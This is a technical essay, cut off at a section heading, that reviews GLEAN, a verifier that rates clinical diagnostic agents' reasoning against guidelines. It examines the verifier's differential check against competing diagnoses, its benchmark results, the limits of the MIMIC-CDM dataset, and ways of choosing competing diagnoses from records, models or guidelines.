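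The verdict moves in the right direction, but not far. GLEAN still rates cholecystitis as more likely right than wrong, even though pancreatitis explains the case at least as well at every step. With α = 1, the probability would have dropped to 13%. The benefit would depend on the hospital's cutoff for sending a case to a doctor. A cutoff of 65% would catch this error, but 55% would be too low.

An implausible competitor can also wrongly increase the support for the predicted diagnosis, because a rating below 0.5 has negative log odds and the formula subtracts them. If both random picks had been implausible, and the better one had scored 0.10 at every step, the probability of cholecystitis would have risen from 71% to 85%. Ignoring competitors that score below 0.5 would be a simple fix, but the published formula doesn't do this.

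The agent's reasoning can also bias the judge at the final step, which carries the most weight. If the agent writes that the patient has cholecystitis, a judge using a pancreatitis guideline may answer NO because of that statement, even if the findings point to pancreatitis. The competing diagnosis would then score too low. Hiding the agent's reasoning during the comparison would avoid this, but the judge could then no longer grade the reasoning.

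### How well GLEAN performed

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B, because the hospital data's terms of use ruled out commercial ones. Each model acted as both the agent and the judge. The researchers generated several trajectories per patient and chose 2,000 for each model, half with correct diagnoses and half with wrong ones.

The researchers compared GLEAN with eight other methods. The simplest is to ask a model directly whether the diagnosis is correct. Another adds the guideline to that question but does not rate individual steps. Self-consistency runs the agent 16 times and measures how often it reaches the same diagnosis. The researchers also trained a verifier on the same labeled trajectories that GLEAN used for calibration. The table gives the area under the curve for each disease, with the smaller agent first.

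| Method | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.82 |
| Direct question with guideline | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Trained verifier | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
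| GLEAN with extra checks on uncertain cases | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.91 |

GLEAN did best for all three diseases. Its probabilities were also more accurate, with Brier scores between 0.05 and 0.12 when the extra checks were on, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for self-consistency. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A verifier that always answered 50% would score 0.25.

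GLEAN can also choose among several attempts at the same case. A single attempt by the smaller agent was right 52% of the time. When the agent made 16 attempts and GLEAN selected the one it rated highest, accuracy rose to 77%, compared with 69% when the answer was selected by self-consistency. For the larger agent, GLEAN raised accuracy from 59% to 78%. These results came from the version without extra checks, so they did not involve the differential check.

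GLEAN also used less compute than self-consistency, because it rates one trajectory instead of generating 16. With three guidelines, it needed 14 model calls per case, compared with 78 for self-consistency. The extra checks raised GLEAN's total to 20 calls and brought the amount of text it processed close to that of self-consistency.

### How much the differential check contributed

In one experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of the differential check by adding it and guideline expansion to the three-guideline version, separately and together. They pooled the results for the three diseases. "Error in confident half" is the share of wrong diagnoses among the 50% of trajectories that GLEAN rated highest.

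| Version | Area under the curve | Error in confident half | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller agent** | | | | |
| Three guidelines | 0.914 | 16.8% | 0.042 | 0.118 |
| With guideline expansion | 0.932 | 14.2% | 0.056 | 0.105 |
| With differential check | 0.930 | 14.4% | 0.057 | 0.106 |
| With both | 0.947 | 13.0% | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| **Larger agent** | | | | |
| Three guidelines | 0.939 | 12.7% | 0.055 | 0.098 |
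| With guideline expansion | 0.947 | 11.7% | 0.063 | 0.091 |
| With differential check | 0.948 | 11.4% | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| With both | 0.956 | 10.8% | 0.065 | 0.085 |

The differential check slightly improved the ranking of diagnoses for both agents. In the more confident half, it removed one or two wrong diagnoses per hundred. Reading one more guideline for the predicted diagnosis helped about as much. Using both worked better than using either alone, so they seem to contribute different information. GLEAN achieved most of its performance without either.

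Even these gains are probably larger than the default version would achieve. For the smaller agent, Zhang and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.935 when only uncertain cases get the extra checks, so the 0.947 in the table seems to come from checking every case. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and trajectories from the same patient aren't independent, so differences of one or two hundredths could be partly due to chance.

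The differential check also made the probabilities less reliable. It raised calibration error for both agents and slightly worsened the Brier score for the larger one. With both extra checks on, giving the competitor more weight by raising α from 0.2 to 0.5 improved the larger agent's area under the curve from 0.956 to 0.960 but increased its calibration error from 0.065 to 0.111. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.2 as a compromise.

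A likely reason is that the calibrator learned from uncorrected ratings. Subtracting a competitor's score shifts the sums, so the calibrator's conversion to probabilities no longer fits them. Refitting the calibrator on corrected ratings might remove the conflict and allow a larger α, but the paper reports no such test.

It also isn't certain that the comparison between diseases produced the gain. Some steps may get a high rating under almost any guideline. A physical examination, for example, is good practice for every patient with abdominal pain. Subtracting the rating under any second guideline would remove some of this inflation, even if the second disease were not a plausible alternative. Zhang and colleagues did not test the check with guidelines for unrelated diseases, which would show how much the choice of competitor matters. Their experiment therefore supports using a second guideline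 more strongly than it supports choosing one for a plausible competing diagnosis.

The choice of competitors may have made the task too easy as well. GLEAN draws them from diagnoses given to patients "with the same disease", and the paper doesn't say how it identifies those patients. If it uses their true disease, the pool for a wrong prediction will contain the correct diagnosis many times, while the pool for a correct prediction will contain only mistakes. A verifier in a hospital could not build such a pool, because the patient's true disease would be unknown.

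### What clinicians thought of the scores

Three clinicians reviewed 50 trajectories of three to eight steps each, some with correct diagnoses and some with incorrect ones. For every step, they saw the agent's observation, reasoning and action, along with GLEAN's confidence and uncertainty scores. They marked the step where the agent first went wrong and the step where it made the key decision that led to the right diagnosis. They also rated GLEAN's scores from 1 to 5.

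The ratings were favorable, averaging 4.36 for how easy the scores were to interpret, 4.12 for how useful they were in reviewing a case, and 4.67 for GLEAN overall. The clinicians largely agreed on the agent's errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One comment was that the scores were "useful to know where to review".

The study measured clinicians' opinions of GLEAN, not its effect on their work. No group reviewed the cases without the scores, so the ratings can't establish whether GLEAN helped anyone find errors or find them faster. Zhang and colleagues could have used the clinicians' answers to test whether confidence falls at the step where the agent goes wrong, which would matter to a busy reviewer, but they don't report this comparison. They also report no results for the decisive correct step. The display showed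 no competing diagnoses, so the study provides little evidence about the differential check. A doctor might find "pancreatitis fits the lipase result better" more useful than a fall in confidence from 71% to 59%.

### Test cases and hospital cases

Every patient in the experiments had one of three diseases, which may make wrong diagnoses unusually easy to spot. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 599 patients from the same dataset, with appendicitis as a fourth disease. The model made 111 errors. It named a condition outside the four target diseases in 82 of them and confused one target disease with another in only 20. The other nine differed from the reference diagnosis in wording or level of detail.

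A verifier could exploit this without using any patient data, by accepting any diagnosis that named one of the four diseases and rejecting everything else. This rule would accept every correct diagnosis and reject 82 of the 111 wrong ones, for an area under the curve of about 0.87. GLEAN scored higher, and its agents may have made different errors, but 0.87 is higher than most of the baselines in the experiments. GLEAN doesn't use such a rule directly, but it could benefit from a similar effect if the target diseases have detailed guidelines and the wrong answers tend to match vaguer ones.

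Hager and colleagues warned that patients who come to a hospital with abdominal pain have a much wider range of diseases than their dataset includes, so any measure that depends on false positives could be misleading. For a verifier, the missing cases are patients with some other disease whom the agent wrongly diagnoses with, say, cholecystitis.

GLEAN also learned its probabilities from a set in which half the diagnoses were wrong, a far higher share than a current agent would produce. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on patients from the same hospital, and one running on Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed 91% of cholecystitis cases, 96% of diverticulitis cases and 98% of pancreatitis cases. GLEAN's scores would be too low for such an agent. If only 10% of diagnoses were wrong and the evidence were equally informative, a GLEAN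 score of 59% would correspond to a true probability of about 93%. New labeled cases could correct this, but a hospital would need many of them because only a few would contain wrong diagnoses.

The errors that remain may also be harder to detect. Bao and colleagues built an agent that gives a probability for its diagnosis, and found four confident errors among 546 admissions, all involving the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. They included cholecystitis diagnosed as gallstones without inflammation, two conditions that share most of their findings. Qiu and colleagues describe a similar patient, whose ultrasound showed gallstones and some fluid around the gallbladder but no thickening of its wall. Their model diagnosed biliary colic (pain from gallstones without inflammation) first, then cholecystitis on the next four attempts. Qiu and colleagues' verifier hides the diagnosis and rates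 only whether the evidence is sufficient, and it gave the wrong answer a high score of 0.85. Comparing the two diagnoses is better suited to this kind of error, but the comparison would depend heavily on one ambiguous scan.

Another of the four confident errors closely resembles the worked example. The patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, and the agent diagnosed cholecystitis without ordering a test for pancreatic enzymes. When Bao and colleagues added the recorded lipase result, the agent kept its diagnosis, but its confidence fell below the threshold for accepting a case without review. GLEAN rates only the steps an agent has taken, so it would have had no lipase result to score. A judge might have marked down a step for skipping the test, but the missing result could not have added support for pancreatitis. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) proposes a verifier that instead checks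 whether the agent has ruled out the alternatives.

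## Why conditions from the same disease cohort are likely to be true alternatives

A differential check can identify the correct diagnosis only if that diagnosis is one of the competitors. GLEAN picks its competitors from the diagnoses its agent gave to patients with the same disease, so Zhang and colleagues consider them "highly likely to be competing alternatives."

An agent's answers for patients with the same disease should show which conditions it confuses with that disease. If it diagnoses some cholecystitis patients with pancreatitis and others with gallstones, those conditions probably look enough like cholecystitis to be worth checking. Collecting them takes little work, and the verifier doesn't need a language model to suggest alternatives.

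The quoted claim is about individual candidates, but a check also needs the list to include the conditions that most wrongly diagnosed patients have. The list could omit these even if each candidate on it has a real chance of being correct.

The pool may also capture confusion in the wrong direction. It shows which diagnoses the agent gives patients who have cholecystitis, but a verifier needs to know what patients have when the agent wrongly diagnoses cholecystitis. *Diagnostic Agreement between Prehospital Emergency and In-Hospital Physicians*, a study of 1,055 emergency call-outs, suggests how much this can matter. The emergency doctors recognized chest wall pain in only 27% of the patients who had it, and in 92% of the missed cases they suspected acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.

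Chest wall pain is therefore an important competing diagnosis when the agent predicts acute coronary syndrome. But it might barely appear in a list of the diagnoses that doctors gave to patients who really had acute coronary syndrome, because doctors are reluctant to dismiss a possible heart attack. A hospital could avoid this problem by following up the patients its agent diagnosed with acute coronary syndrome and listing the conditions that the misdiagnosed ones turned out to have.

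### Three meanings of "disease cohort"

A disease cohort can be a group of conditions that share a presentation, such as the common causes of breathlessness, or a group that belongs to one organ system or one guideline, such as lung diseases. In medical research, "cohort" usually means a group of patients, such as those whose records make up a dataset.

These groups can differ considerably. In *Reasons for acute referrals to hospital from general practitioners and out-of-hours doctors*, Blinkenberg, Hetlevik and colleagues (2022) linked Norwegian doctors' referrals in 2017 to the patients' discharge diagnoses. Of 8,371 patients referred with breathing symptoms, 12% had heart failure, 11% pneumonia, 8% chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), 4% a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and 3% asthma. A cohort of lung diseases would leave out heart failure, the most common of these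 diagnoses. If the cohort followed the chapters of ICD-10, the international coding system for diseases, it would also leave out pulmonary embolism, which ICD-10 classes as a circulatory disease.

GLEAN draws its pool of competing diagnoses from a patient cohort, and the justification for this depends on those conditions presenting similarly. The pool will contain good competitors only if the patients in the dataset resemble the patients whose diagnoses the verifier will check.

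### The argument for using a cohort

Zhang and colleagues give their reason in a single sentence. A fuller version of the argument would be:

1. Conditions in the same cohort share many findings.
2. The findings that suggested the predicted diagnosis therefore suggest the other conditions too.
3. Those conditions are common enough among the hospital's patients to matter.
4. Normally, only one of them explains the patient's illness.

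If all this is true and the prediction is wrong, the correct diagnosis is probably another member of the cohort.

There is a gap in this reasoning, because conditions outside the cohort may share the same findings. The argument also needs these outsiders to be rare, and coverage measures whether they are. For patients with similar findings,

coverage = P(the correct diagnosis is a competitor) / P(the prediction is wrong)

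Suppose the predicted diagnosis has a 0.70 probability of being correct, so 0.30 lies elsewhere. The table shows two possible cohorts, with illustrative numbers.

| | Cohort with most alternatives | Cohort with few alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Competing diagnoses in the cohort | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| All other conditions | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Coverage | 83% | 33% |

Among 1,000 such patients, 300 predictions would be wrong. A verifier that always recognized the correct diagnosis when it was on the list would catch 250 of these errors with the first cohort and 100 with the second. If it recognized the correct diagnosis only 80% of the time, it would catch 200 and 80. Perfecting this weaker verifier would catch 20 more errors with the second cohort, while switching it from the second cohort to the first would catch 120 more. Working on the choice of competing diagnoses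 could therefore help much more than working on the verifier.

A verifier can sometimes catch a wrong prediction even when the correct diagnosis isn't on its list, because another wrong diagnosis may fit better than the prediction. But it could not then identify the patient's condition.

### Mimics from other organ systems

Some misdiagnoses are closely related to the true disease. *Delayed diagnosis of pneumonia in the emergency department* describes 435 patients at a hospital in Dijon, France, 74 of whom had pneumonia that the emergency department missed at first. Doctors had diagnosed 13 of the 74 with bronchitis or a flare-up of COPD or asthma, and another 10 with a viral respiratory infection. A cohort of chest diseases would have included both pneumonia and these 23 patients' first diagnoses.

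But that is only 31% of the missed cases. Another 13 patients had an unexplained fever, which is not a competing disease. Patients with a delayed diagnosis were also twice as likely to have come in after a fall (16% against 8%). Pneumonia can weaken an older person enough to cause a fall, but few lists of conditions that resemble pneumonia would start from a fall.

Doctors also mistake heart and lung conditions for each other. In the study of emergency call-outs, they suspected heart failure or fluid in the lungs in 30% of the pneumonia cases they missed, and COPD in 22% of the heart failure cases they missed.

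Pulmonary embolism and anxiety are a more dangerous pair to confuse. Both can cause chest pain, breathlessness and a racing heart, but pulmonary embolism is a must-not-miss diagnosis, while anxiety is a mental health condition. A verifier that checked a prediction of panic disorder only against other anxiety disorders would miss pulmonary embolism as an alternative. *POCUS for Thrombus* lists acute coronary syndrome, heart failure and respiratory disease as frequent diagnoses in patients who have a pulmonary embolism, so even the usual misdiagnoses as other physical conditions span two organ systems.

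Language models can also list anxiety as a possible diagnosis in cardiac cases. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* examined how GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ranked possible diagnoses for otherwise similar men and women. Its accuracy differed significantly by gender in 11 cases, and in four of these it ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for women. When the patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, anxiety had an average rank of 6.5 for women and 8.1 for men. Anxiety was usually well down the list, so this is weak evidence that the model would have named it as the diagnosis, but it does show that the model included a psychiatric condition among the alternatives to heart disease.

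Grouping conditions by presentation solves part of the problem. *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness* followed up 662 emergency patients and found a few whose dizziness came from a stroke or a transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) that doctors had missed. Doctors had first diagnosed five of these patients with an inner-ear disorder. A cohort of conditions that cause dizziness should include stroke, which a cohort of ear diseases would omit.

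Presentation cohorts have gaps too, because they depend on what doctors already associate with a symptom. *Pulmonary embolism with abdominal pain as the chief complaint* notes that standard descriptions of pulmonary embolism mention chest pain and breathlessness but not abdominal pain, and that early reviews of sudden abdominal pain left pulmonary embolism out of the differential diagnosis. The paper cites estimates that 30% of patients with a missed pulmonary embolism die, compared with 2.5% to 10% of those in hospital with the condition.

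Building the cohort from hospital records might not help. *Derivation of an updated brief multivariable prediction model to detect panic-related anxiety* explains that panic attacks account for a substantial share of emergency visits for chest pain that doesn't come from the heart, and that doctors often miss them. In *Chief Complaints, Underlying Diagnoses, and Mortality in Adult, Non-trauma Emergency Department Visits*, only 136 of 17,177 Danish patients with chest pain left with a diagnosis of a mental or behavioral disorder. If doctors there overlooked many panic attacks, a cohort based on their records would make anxiety look like a much less plausible alternative than it is.

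### A dataset that always contains the answer

MIMIC-CDM, the dataset used to test GLEAN, avoids almost all of these difficulties. Hager and colleagues searched the hospital's diagnostic codes for the four abdominal diseases. They then read the discharge summaries and kept only patients whose first listed diagnosis was one of the four. They also removed patients without a physical examination, laboratory tests or abdominal imaging, and those whose history already named the disease. This left 957 patients with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis, 538 with pancreatitis and 257 with diverticulitis.

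These choices suited a study of how models gather information, but they also guarantee that the correct diagnosis is one of four conditions. GLEAN's tests left out appendicitis, so only three were possible. If the agent wrongly predicted cholecystitis, the patient had to have either diverticulitis or pancreatitis, and a verifier that always used those two as competitors would have had 100% coverage. GLEAN doesn't choose its competitors this way, but its tests can't show how well it would work when the correct diagnosis is outside a small, familiar group.

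When Hager and colleagues compared the models with four physicians, they added 20 patients with gastritis, a urinary tract infection, acid reflux or a hernia, so that the physicians would be less likely to notice that the same four diseases kept recurring and exploit the pattern.

Standard tests also distinguish the four diseases well, which is partly why Hager and colleagues chose them. In 83% of the appendicitis cases, the radiologist's report directly described an appendix that was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. A differential check should do well when every patient has one of a few diseases and the record usually contains a finding that tells them apart.

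*BRIDGE* (2025), a later benchmark of clinical text, narrows the problem further by turning the dataset into a multiple-choice question with the four diseases as the only options. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the dataset an "ideal testbed" for differential diagnosis because the four conditions are common and their presentations overlap. The dataset is well suited to testing whether a system can tell these four diseases apart, but not whether a list of competing diagnoses includes the right one.

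*MedGuideX* (2026) tests models on 1,000 of the patients, 250 with each disease, which makes pancreatitis as common as appendicitis. Among Norwegian patients referred with abdominal pain, Blinkenberg and colleagues found 814 with pancreatitis and 3,166 with appendicitis, a ratio of about 1 to 4. If a finding is three times as probable under pancreatitis as under appendicitis, and these are the only possible diagnoses, the probability of pancreatitis would be 75% in the balanced test but only about 44% among the Norwegian patients. A competing diagnosis that is more probable in the test could therefore be less probable on a real ward, even if the verifier weighs the finding correctly in both.

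### How much the same four conditions cover on a ward

Abdominal pain has many other causes. In the Norwegian study, doctors referred 27,052 patients with abdominal pain. Of these, 7,127 (26%) had appendicitis, gallstones, diverticular disease or pancreatitis, and another 7,127 left hospital with no diagnosis more specific than abdominal or pelvic pain.

The share of patients with one of the four conditions varies with how doctors select the patients. In *Antibiotic Practice in Patients With Acute Abdomen*, the four conditions accounted for more than half of 331 admissions to a Danish hospital for severe abdominal illness. They were less common among the 833 patients admitted with acute abdominal pain in *Clinical diagnostic accuracy of acute colonic diverticulitis* and among the patients at an emergency department in *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance*.

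| Patients | Four conditions together | Pain with no specific cause |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CDM | 100% | 0% |
| 331 Danish admissions | 59% | 29% |
| 833 admissions with abdominal pain | 36% | 23% |
| Emergency department | 28% | 37% |
| 27,052 Norwegian referrals | 26% | 26% |

The comparison is approximate because the last three studies count gallstones or biliary disease, while MIMIC-CDM counts only cholecystitis. Still, a cohort of every patient in the dataset would include only a quarter to three-fifths of the patients in these hospitals.

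The best cohort also depends on the patient's age. Among the 833 admissions, 11% of patients under 65 had appendicitis, compared with 2% of older patients. Gastrointestinal cancer was more common in the older group, at about 4% compared with under 1%. For many older patients, a fixed list of diagnoses for abdominal pain would waste a place on appendicitis and might omit cancer.

These shares describe everyone with abdominal pain, whereas coverage concerns patients whose diagnosis is wrong. *A new adult appendicitis score improves diagnostic accuracy of acute appendicitis* comes closer to measuring coverage. Doctors suspected appendicitis in 829 patients, and 436 of them turned out not to have it. Of those 436, 19 had diverticulitis and 9 had cholecystitis. The study doesn't list pancreatitis separately, so the other three conditions in MIMIC-CDM would cover only 6% to 22% of the errors, depending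 on how many of the 68 patients with an unnamed "other specific" diagnosis had pancreatitis.

By far the largest group, 259 patients, had pain with no specific cause. This diagnosis has few characteristic findings and doctors reach it mainly by excluding other conditions, so a guideline for it would give a judge little to compare with the patient's record. Mistaking such pain for appendicitis still matters because it can lead to unnecessary surgery. Of the 477 patients in the study whose appendix was removed, 87 turned out not to have needed the operation for appendicitis. A check could instead include "none of these conditions" as a competitor, which the judge would choose if the findings expected in appendicitis were missing.

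An agent that has seen a scan should make different errors from a doctor who only suspects appendicitis. Once tests have ruled out most causes, the remaining mistakes probably involve conditions closer to the correct diagnosis. The four confident errors that Bao and colleagues found all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas, which suggests a cohort based on nearby organs could work better at the end of a case than at the start. Neither those four errors nor the suspected appendicitis cases are enough to estimate coverage for a current agent.

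The most dangerous conditions may also be missing from the cohort. *Health care utilization of patients with acute abdominal pain* studied German emergency patients, 11,166 of whom were admitted to hospital. The diagnoses with the highest hospital mortality were sepsis, blocked blood flow to the bowel, pancreatic cancer and bowel obstruction, none of which is among the four in MIMIC-CDM. A list could therefore have high coverage and still miss the errors most likely to kill a patient.

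### Competitors that look too much alike

Including the correct diagnosis helps only if the findings can separate it from the predicted one. Zhao, Hauke and colleagues (2026) tested this with images alone in *Can Agents Distinguish Visually Hard-to-Separate Diseases in a Zero-Shot Setting?* Models had to distinguish melanoma from atypical but benign moles in 509 skin images, and fluid in the lungs from pneumonia in 1,739 chest X-rays. Guessing would be right about half the time, and most of the single models scored between 50% and 70%.

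The researchers then built a system that resembles a differential check. Two agents each argue for one diagnosis, and a third compares their arguments with the image. Using Google's Gemini 3 Flash for all three roles raised accuracy from 66.5% to 77.6% on the skin images, but only from 60.2% to 64.6% on the X-rays. Asking the model three times and taking a majority vote gave 68.6% and 60.1%, so the improvement seems to come from the comparison and not just from the extra computation.

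Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, reached 70.9% on the X-rays without such a debate. A verifier with that accuracy would still be wrong in nearly three out of ten cases. If a cohort had 83% coverage and the verifier recognized the correct diagnosis 70% of the time, the verifier would catch only 58% of errors. It would also reject some correct diagnoses in favor of a lookalike.

The models had no medical history, temperature or blood tests, which would often help to distinguish pneumonia from fluid caused by heart failure. So a close competing diagnosis is still worth checking, but the right result may be to request another test.

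### Diseases that occur together, and forms of one disease

Patients can have two competing diagnoses at once, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, but their dataset includes only X-rays labeled with only one of the two conditions. The patients in MIMIC-CDM likewise have only one of its four diseases. Because both datasets exclude patients with more than one of the conditions, evidence for one condition is also evidence against the others.

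In medicine, Occam's razor favors a single diagnosis that explains everything, while Hickam's dictum, as *Navigating Medicine’s Uncertainties* puts it, is that "patients can have as many diseases as they damn well please." *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes a patient whose chest pain, trouble breathing and vomiting of blood together suggested Boerhaave syndrome, a rupture of the esophagus. The patient actually had a collapsed lung, pancreatitis and bleeding in the upper digestive tract.

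In the German study, 21.8% of the 16,919 emergency patients who did not stay in hospital had more than one recorded diagnosis. That figure probably overstates how common the problem is, because a doctor may record "abdominal pain" alongside the disease that caused it, or may record an old condition unrelated to the visit.

A check that subtracts the competitor's score wrongly penalizes a correct diagnosis when the patient also has the competing disease. Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who also has heart failure. The findings will fit heart failure well, so GLEAN's formula will reduce the support for pneumonia. A better comparison would consider pneumonia alone, heart failure alone, and both together. Heart failure should count against pneumonia only to the extent that it explains the findings without pneumonia.

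Cohorts can also contain several forms of the same disease. Unstable angina and non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction (NSTEMI), a type of heart attack, usually both result from a narrowed or partly blocked artery supplying the heart. The main difference is that an NSTEMI damages the heart muscle, which raises blood levels of a protein called troponin. Most other findings fit both, and guidelines often cover them together. Using the guideline for one to challenge a diagnosis of the other would produce a near tie and lower the verifier's confidence for no good reason.

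Whether to separate angina from heart attack depends on the decision. If the question is whether the patient has an emergency affecting the heart's blood supply, the verifier should combine them and compare the combined diagnosis with pulmonary embolism or chest wall pain. If the treatment depends on whether the heart muscle is damaged, it should compare them with each other on the troponin results alone. Diagnostic codes don't determine which conditions to combine. In the Norwegian study, angina accounted for 10% of chest pain referrals, heart attacks for 12% and chronic coronary disease for 4%, all under separate codes, so a list based on codes could consist entirely of forms of coronary disease.

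GLEAN's pool probably has some of this problem. Hager and colleagues found that Meditron, a medical language model, diagnosed most of their cholecystitis patients with "gallstones" and did not mention inflammation. If GLEAN's agents did the same, many of the competing diagnoses for cholecystitis would be incomplete descriptions of the same illness. The distinction can matter for treatment, but evidence of gallstones is poor evidence against cholecystitis, because gallstones usually cause it.

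### Random, similar and probable competitors

GLEAN picks two competitors at random from the cohort, but Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether they remove repeated diagnoses first. If they keep the repeats, a condition that the agent named 50 times is far more likely to be picked than one it named once, so the selection favors the agent's most common confusions. If they remove them, a rare slip is as likely to be picked as a frequent mistake.

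Another option is to choose conditions with similar names or neighboring codes. Yang, Lyng and colleagues (2026) needed plausible wrong answers for *MedicalBench*, which tests whether models can tell which conditions a hospital record supports. They drew some according to how common each condition was, and recorded how far apart the codes were in the ICD hierarchy. They chose others because their names were similar in meaning to that of a condition in the record.

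Their example of similar names is "obesity" and "BMI 30–39", which are in different parts of the ICD hierarchy. This pair works well in a test of careful reading, but the two are not useful competitors, because a patient with a body mass index of 37 has both. Choosing conditions by similar names tends to produce synonyms and subtypes. Choosing neighboring codes has the same weakness, since angina and heart attack are next to each other. It also leaves out competitors in other chapters, such as pulmonary embolism for a patient with suspected pneumonia.

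A third method, suggested by the aim of the check, is to choose the conditions most likely to be correct if the prediction is wrong. Suppose an agent diagnoses pneumonia in a breathless patient, with a 0.70 probability of being right. The other possibilities are heart failure (0.12), a COPD flare-up (0.07), pulmonary embolism (0.05), acute bronchitis (0.03), anxiety (0.01) and various rarer conditions (0.02). These numbers are illustrative.

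| How the verifier picks two competitors | Competitors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Similar names | Viral pneumonia, aspiration pneumonia | 0% |
| Same ICD chapter | COPD flare-up, acute bronchitis | 33% |
| At random from the five named conditions | Varies | 37% on average |
| Highest probability | Heart failure, COPD flare-up | 63% |

Choosing competitors with similar names does worst because both are forms of the predicted disease. In this example, choosing from the same ICD chapter does slightly worse than choosing at random because it excludes heart failure. Real cases will vary, but if the probabilities are right, no other pair can have higher coverage than the two most probable alternatives.

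Estimating those probabilities is the difficult part. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, took them from an expert system, a program built on rules that doctors wrote. For each disease, medical experts had scored how often each finding occurs in patients with the disease and how strongly it suggests that disease. The system used these scores to rank up to five diseases per patient. They trained a small language model to produce similar lists, covering 575 rare diseases, from conversations with patients, and gave its suggestions to GPT-4o.

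On conversations written by GPT-4o, the suggestions raised the share of cases with the correct disease among GPT-4o's top five diagnoses from 56.8% to 74.4%. Its first choice was right in 33.1% of cases, up from 28.7%. If a verifier had used the other four diagnoses on each list as competitors, its coverage would have risen from 39% to 62%. When GPT-4o suggested the rare diseases itself, the top-five share fell to 52.7%, so telling a model to think of more possibilities was not enough.

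These gains are probably larger than they would be in a clinic. Schumacher and colleagues generated the test patients with the same expert system, gave each a rare disease from its list, and kept only the cases in which the system ranked that disease first. As in MIMIC-CDM, the correct answer was always in a known set. They did not test whether the suggestions would help or distract when most patients had common illnesses.

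A verifier that takes its probabilities from the diagnosing model can also repeat that model's mistakes. If the model diagnosed pneumonia because it overlooked the signs of a clot, it will also rate pulmonary embolism as improbable and leave it off the list. Historical frequencies from the hospital's own patients, grouped by presentation and age, would be a more independent starting point, though they would undercount any diagnoses that the hospital's doctors tend to miss.

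Probability also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. In the pneumonia example, replacing the COPD flare-up with pulmonary embolism would lower coverage from 63% to 57%, but the check would include the condition most likely to kill the patient if the agent had missed it. Adding pulmonary embolism as a third competitor would avoid this trade-off and raise coverage to 80%, but it would require reading one more guideline.

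## How competing diagnoses are selected from clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines are a more independent source of competing diagnoses than hospital records or the diagnosing model, because specialists have already written down which conditions resemble each other and how to tell them apart. If a verifier takes its competing diagnoses from the records or the model, it will miss the conditions that the doctors or the model overlook.

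A guideline can contain four kinds of information that are useful for checking a model's reasoning. Diagnostic criteria are the findings a doctor needs to make the diagnosis, such as a raised troponin for a heart attack. Exclusions are findings that rule the condition out. Named differentials are other conditions the doctor should consider, and distinguishing tests separate them from the main condition.

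GLEAN retrieves guidelines for the predicted diagnosis, but it takes the competing diagnoses from a pool of the agent's own answers rather than from the differentials those guidelines name. When the agent predicts cholecystitis, a verifier needs to compare that diagnosis with conditions that doctors might mistake for it. The differentials in a cholecystitis guideline are such conditions, unlike the answers in GLEAN's pool.

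### From passages on fever to a list of rivals

Turning guideline text into such a list takes some work. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built a diagnostic model at the Chinese company Baidu, found that guidelines scatter the information about a symptom across chapters. Their paper, *Dr. Assistant*, gives fever as an example. In the passage on the common cold, fever is usually absent or low, and there may be a sore throat or hoarseness. The passage on influenza describes fever with chills and aching muscles. The passage on tuberculosis of the lungs describes a low fever with fatigue and night sweats, and bacteria that a sputum test may detect.

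Guo and colleagues assemble these pieces in three stages, and physicians correct the results of each. A language model first lists the symptoms in the guideline, and the physicians standardize the names, so that "chest hurt" becomes "chest pain". The model then lists the diseases that could cause each symptom. Finally, it fills in the evidence and tests for each disease from the guideline.

Suppose an agent has diagnosed influenza. The three passages would give a verifier two rivals:

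| Competing diagnosis | Favors the competitor | Favors influenza | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cold | Little or no fever | Fever with chills, aching muscles | None in the passage |
| Tuberculosis | Low fever with night sweats | Sudden chills, aching muscles | Sputum test |

The table leaves out sore throat and fatigue because both are also common in influenza. A passage about one disease describes what is typical of it, so someone still has to compare the passages to see which findings distinguish one disease from another.

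Even then, the verifier has no likelihood ratios. When a guideline describes fever in colds as "usually absent or low", that could mean that 10% of cold patients have a high fever, or that 20% do. If 80% of influenza patients have one, the likelihood ratio is 8 in the first case and 4 in the second. The numbers have to come from studies, hospital records or a model's estimate. Without them, the verifier can use only the direction of the evidence.

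### Starting from a symptom, a disease or a category

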